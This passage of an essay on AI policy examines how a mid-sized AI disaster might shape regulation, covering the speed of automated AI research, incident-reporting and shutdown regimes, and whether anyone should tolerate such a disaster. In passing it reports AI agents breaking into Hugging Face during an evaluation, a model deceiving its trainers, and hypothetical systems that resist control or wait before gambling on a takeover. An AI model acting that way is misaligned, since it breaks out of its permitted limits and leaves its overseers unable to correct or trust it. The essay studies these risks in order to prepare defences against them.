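The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also impatient. They were working on an evaluation, so the break-in is good evidence that AI systems will take reckless risks for small goals. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had an ambition it could achieve only by waiting.

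### When AI does most AI research

After a late disaster, investigators could study a system very close to the most dangerous ones, and fewer people could dismiss the failure as irrelevant. But the next system might arrive before the investigators finished.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI software could improve once AI systems do all the research on it. Better software provides more, or more capable, AI researchers, which then improve the software faster. On the central estimates, the first doubling in software quality takes about four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After 17 months, software quality has doubled nine times, compared with just under four times at a constant pace. Progress is then ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

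If a disaster happened as AI progress began accelerating to ten times today's pace, a law that took 18 months to come into force would do so just after progress reached that speed. If the disaster happened once progress had reached that speed, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it would in 15 years at today's pace.

The acceleration may never happen, because good ideas could become harder to find faster than the number of AI researchers grows. Chan and colleagues compare these effects with a number called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if it is above 1 and fades if it is below. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend below 1. Experiments may also need more computing power than is available, and long training runs can take three months or more, no matter how good the researchers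 are.

Partial automation already seems to be speeding up at least one company. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain.

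Outsiders can't properly check these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain much of it.

Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that faster research leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next one. Faster research could also shorten the period in which a useful warning is possible. Suppose capability must double six times to get from a system that can frighten people to one that can take over. This would take two years at four months per doubling, but only about ten weeks at ten times the speed. If the chance of a deadly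 accident is 5% each month, the chance of at least one during this period falls from 71% to 12%. The real fall could be smaller, because many more AI systems would be at work and accidents might happen more often.

Automated research would also give a system more reason to wait, because a system that designs its own successor has a much better chance of passing on its goals than one that human researchers keep retraining. Accidents caused by a system gambling too early might therefore become rarer when people most needed the warning.

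People might also find it harder to learn from accidents. Chan and colleagues warn that as researchers do less of the work themselves, they could lose the expertise needed to find and fix problems. Investigators might then have to use other AI systems to find out what had gone wrong, without knowing whether those systems had the same fault. AI could also speed up safety research, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

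Countries would be most tempted to race at this point. If progress were ten times as fast, a country that stopped for three months while its rival continued would fall behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A pause that both countries kept would also be more valuable, because it would hold back more progress.

### When an intermediate date is best

A disaster can reduce the danger through regulation only if the rules that follow suit the dangerous systems, are still in force when those systems arrive, and apply before it is too late. The table gives an invented probability for each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold.

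| Date of the disaster | Rules suit the dangerous systems | Still in force | Apply in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years before the danger | 20% | 40% | 100% | 8% |
| Three years before | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Three months before | 90% | 100% | 5% | 4.5% |

The intermediate date does best here because I assumed that early rules become outdated and late rules take too long. An early disaster could do slightly better if it led to a lasting agency that kept its rules up to date. If the agency raised the first two chances to 60% and 80%, the early total would be 48%. A late disaster would do better still if officials could halt development almost immediately. If they had a 60% chance of acting in time, the late total would rise to 54%.

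Automated research could remove the advantage of the intermediate date. At ten times today's pace, three years of progress would take less than four months. If that reduced the chance that rules applied in time from 90% to 10%, the intermediate total would be about 6%, lower than the total for an early disaster, even if nobody repealed the rules.

The table also counts every successful response as equally valuable, but extra time may be worth more late in AI development. Bensinger made rough guesses about a relatively hopeful world in which general AI arrives in 2050 and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. He thought a ten-year delay would raise that chance to 20%, or about one percentage point a year. Having 15 years to work with general AI before anyone could destroy the world with it would raise the chance to 55%, or three points a year. At those rates, a two-year halt at that stage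 would be worth slightly more than a five-year delay decades earlier. However, Bensinger called the 15 years impossible and expected the first developer to have between three months and five years.

An intermediate date is therefore best if AI systems fail visibly before they can take over, AI progress doesn't speed up too much, and governments can act within a year or two but not within weeks. Governments would also have to respond by restraining AI development, because if they raced instead, having three years left would only give them longer to race.

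Nobody would know at the time whether a disaster was early, intermediate or late. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Kokotajlo now expects the rapid acceleration of AI research in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes both, reports that most people who worry about such extreme risks still think the risks are a few years away. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

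If the hospital deaths happened in May 2027 and Congress took 18 months to pass and apply a law, the law would take effect in November 2028. That would probably be too late if Kokotajlo is right, but it could be years before the danger if Naam is right about how slowly AI is improving at real work.

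## Plans made before the disaster

Governments could save much of those 18 months by doing some of the work before a disaster. Officials who already have a bill, an investigator and a list of people to call can act in the first week instead of spending it arguing about what to propose.

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". This helps anyone with a finished proposal and a powerful sponsor, not only the free-market economists Friedman hoped it would help. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its drafters could work that fast partly because the Justice Department had wanted wider surveillance powers for years. Congress had refused some similar powers after the Oklahoma City bombing. After an AI disaster, the finished proposal could be a strict safety law or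 a plan to merge the AI companies.

### The case for preparing

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that a dangerous system's first serious failure would also be the last, so planning for a smaller one seemed pointless. If smaller failures are likely, planning is most useful when governments might respond well or badly, because a plan would change little if they were sure to respond well without it or badly despite it. In the invented example with four responses, a plan that shifted just over four percentage points from narrow fixes to restraint would reverse the result.

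Some of this preparation is ordinary political work, such as drafting bills, finding sponsors in several parties and deciding who will brief ministers and foreign governments in the first three days after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommends ways to prepare for one.

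Experts can also agree beforehand on what should alarm them. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that people in AI safety once agreed they would want to stop everything if a model deceived its trainers. When an experiment at Anthropic produced evidence of this, they argued about what it meant, and the chance to act on it passed. She may exaggerate how much they had agreed, but a written commitment would at least have made it harder for them to change their minds. Before Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he had said that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Such a promise is more useful if the person making it also describes what evidence would be enough.

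A written trigger also protects against the opposite mistake of using a plan too readily. People who have spent years on a plan will be tempted to use it, and may present a minor failure as the disaster they were waiting for. If they do this repeatedly, officials may stop listening to them.

### Who reports, who decides and how fast

Three published designs cover different parts of the response. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) describes what a company would have to tell its own government. Gomez and colleagues ask when other countries need to know, and Gruetzemacher asks who may order a shutdown.

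| | Ortega | Gomez and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The AI developer | Nobody specified | Left to other work |
| What triggers action | Any event that weakens the developer's case for safety | Severe harm across borders, or one of three dangers before any harm | A loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse |
| Who may act | A government agency | No body named | Automatic systems, or officials of rising seniority |
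| How fast | Report within 24 hours of discovery | No deadline | At once if automatic, otherwise step by step |

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, using test results to argue that the system poses no unacceptable danger. If a company claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, then found it guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation, the company would have to tell the agency within 24 hours, even if there was no blackout. The agency could coordinate the emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents, and order all relevant developers to improve their precautions.

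Nuclear operators already report events that are far from disasters. In 2024, one told the US regulator that a structure meant to contain radiation after a meltdown had been out of service for eight hours, although no meltdown was expected.

The 24 hours start when the company discovers the event, so a company that doesn't look may never have to report. A company could also avoid reports by claiming very little in its safety case, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case and insist on some broad claims. The larger gap is that the proposal covers only systems the public can use, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal evaluation. Ortega says developers could in principle write safety cases for internal systems too.

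Gomez and colleagues sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit only an alert and those that other countries can ignore. An incident needs coordination, even before anyone is hurt, if a developer loses control of its system, a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model's weights are removed from the company's control. For other incidents, officials ask how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it.

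One of the criteria pools incidents that share a cause, which would be especially useful in the hospital case. California's SB 53 has no such provision. If 200 hospitals each lost 20 patients, for a total of 4,000 deaths, the developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents, none of which met the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties.

But the criteria are applied in a fixed order, and the first is whether AI played a part. If a hospital blamed a power failure, its report might be discarded before anyone compared it with the others. In their own trial, Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An agency using these criteria should therefore keep discarded reports and look at them again when similar ones arrive.

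*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) adds that the triggers will work only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. The developer usually sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it. The US–China incident channel could carry a warning once a government had one, but an official would still have to decide to send it.

Gruetzemacher proposes different shutdown procedures depending on what has gone wrong. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic "circuit-breakers" would disconnect them at a preset threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If a system is actively resisting control, each harsher step would need approval from someone more senior. Shutting down power stations would need very strong evidence and approval from the highest political authority, because it could disrupt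 food, water and medical care for billions of people. As a rough rule, a shutdown would be justified only if the runaway system were doing about as much damage as the shutdown would.

Leaders will approve a shutdown sooner if people can survive it. A health minister won't switch off the software in intensive care if no nurse remembers how to run the ward without it, so keeping staff trained also keeps a shutdown available as an option. Gruetzemacher leaves out how officials would detect and verify a loss of control. In the first hours of the hospital disaster, they might not know whether the software was malfunctioning or resisting them, so they might not know which procedure to follow.

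### The same disaster in two countries

Suppose two similar countries use the same intensive-care software. Over one weekend, 4,000 patients in each country die because of it, too quickly for either government to save them.

The first country has made no preparations. Hospitals blame power failures and a bad update. The developer notices the pattern on Monday and calls its lawyers. On Thursday the intelligence agency finds a rival state's spying software in two of the hospitals. The software has been there for months and had nothing to do with the deaths, but ministers have no other explanation, so they accuse the rival. Parliament then votes for more military AI. Investigators establish the real cause five months later. The only draft law ready by then is the health ministry's, which would require doctors to approve changes to ventilator settings.

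In the second country, hospitals and developers must report within 24 hours. By Monday evening an investigator has matched the reports and taken the developer's logs. She finds the spying software too, but the logs show that the fatal commands came from the hospital system itself. A bill covering training and internal use already has sponsors in the two largest parties, and parliament passes it in ten weeks. The law is weaker than the draft because the largest developer persuaded the finance ministry to raise the spending threshold. The interior minister, who has emergency power to halt AI projects, offers to exempt one company if it gives the police its best model.

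Existential risk probably rises in the first country. It probably falls in the second, unless the interior minister gets his way.

| Preparation | Route to higher risk that it helps to close | Route that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Blaming a rival for lack of evidence | Racing even when the cause is known |
| Independent investigator | Relying on the developer's account | Secrecy about military systems |
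| Drafted law | A hasty rule about the visible failure | Lobbying, or a draft that has gone out of date |
| Warnings to other countries | Retaliation for an accident | Disbelief on the other side |
| Power to shut systems down | Action that comes too late | Use of the power for political control |

Anyone who can declare an emergency can use the powers written for it. Gruetzemacher says a recovery that concentrated power would be inadequate, but no one in the framework is responsible for preventing it. Requiring more senior approval for harsher steps restrains a reckless official but not a reckless head of government.

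Expiry dates help less than they seem to. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. South Africa's constitution has a stronger rule: a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members. The proposed Frontier Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary renew a halt without asking Congress.

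A legislature's veto also works only if legislators can meet and soldiers let them. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past the troops and voted it down within hours. They might have failed if the president had controlled AI systems that could do the soldiers' work.

Some preparations could make war more likely. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots. Let's be ready* expresses the hope that prepared governments could shut down dangerous AI development "within weeks rather than years". Its author, who admits to not being a diplomat and not knowing what the preparation would involve, suggests that officials who had already heard the case for military intervention would accept it sooner if it became necessary. Those officials might also be quicker to accept an unnecessary intervention, for example after mistaking a foreign company's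 accident for an attack.

### Should anyone tolerate a smaller disaster?

If the hospital deaths had been spread over a month, the prepared country could have stopped most of them after the first reports, but it would have had less public anger to help pass its bill. Anyone who accepts the hopeful forecast that a disaster would make humanity safer therefore faces the uncomfortable question of whether people who could prevent one should let it happen.

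The argument for tolerating a mid-sized AI disaster is that it could prevent more deaths than it causes. About eight billion people are alive, so a disaster that kills 4,000 would do this, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in two million. Counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller. A related argument is that preventing small failures is dangerous, because people then trust AI with more and more, and the first failure they can't prevent is enormous.

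The same arithmetic applies when a disaster raises existential risk. In the example with four responses, the risk rose by 0.2 percentage points, which would mean 16 million more expected deaths if all of that were risk of extinction. Someone who thinks a disaster is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount should expect the 4,000 deaths and no benefit.

Uncertainty alone doesn't quite defeat the argument, though. Suppose someone thinks the disaster has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 45% chance of raising it by one. She should expect the disaster to save eight million lives on average. But nobody has good enough evidence to tell 55% from 45% here, since changing one guess about the danger of a race reversed the earlier result. It would be reckless to let thousands of people die because of that difference.

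The deaths, by contrast, would be certain, and the patients wouldn't have agreed to die to influence AI policy. Their deaths would do good only by frightening other people, so anyone who allowed the deaths for that purpose would be using the patients as a means. Many people who would divert a runaway train towards one person to save five would refuse to do this. Some philosophers think even the rule against using people this way can be broken when enough lives are at stake, and extinction is the obvious case. But they would presumably want to be much surer of the benefit than anyone can be about the political effects of a disaster.

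An engineer who finds the fault in the hospital software and says nothing isn't a bystander either, because patients depend on people like her to speak up. A researcher choosing a career is a harder case. She may think a line of work would prevent some deaths soon but hide a deeper problem that kills more people later. She has no duty to spend years on it, and she can argue openly that others shouldn't. But secretly obstructing their work would be much closer to the engineer's silence.

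Tolerating a disaster would also destroy the trust that the hopeful forecast relies on. For that forecast to come true, the public would need to believe safety researchers who warned after the hospital deaths that worse was coming. If it emerged that some of them had known about the fault and kept quiet, people would have good reason to ignore the rest, and AI companies would have an excuse to shut out independent evaluators.

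Even hoping for a disaster does some of this damage, and Elmore calls it callous. Someone who replied to her essay suggests hoping for windows of opportunity instead, which is better provided the window can open without deaths. Evaluators can demonstrate dangerous behaviour in a closed test, or remove a model's safety training and see what it does. These demonstrations frighten people less than a disaster would, but researchers can repeat them, show them to legislators and explain the cause, all of which would be hard with the deaths in 200 hospitals.
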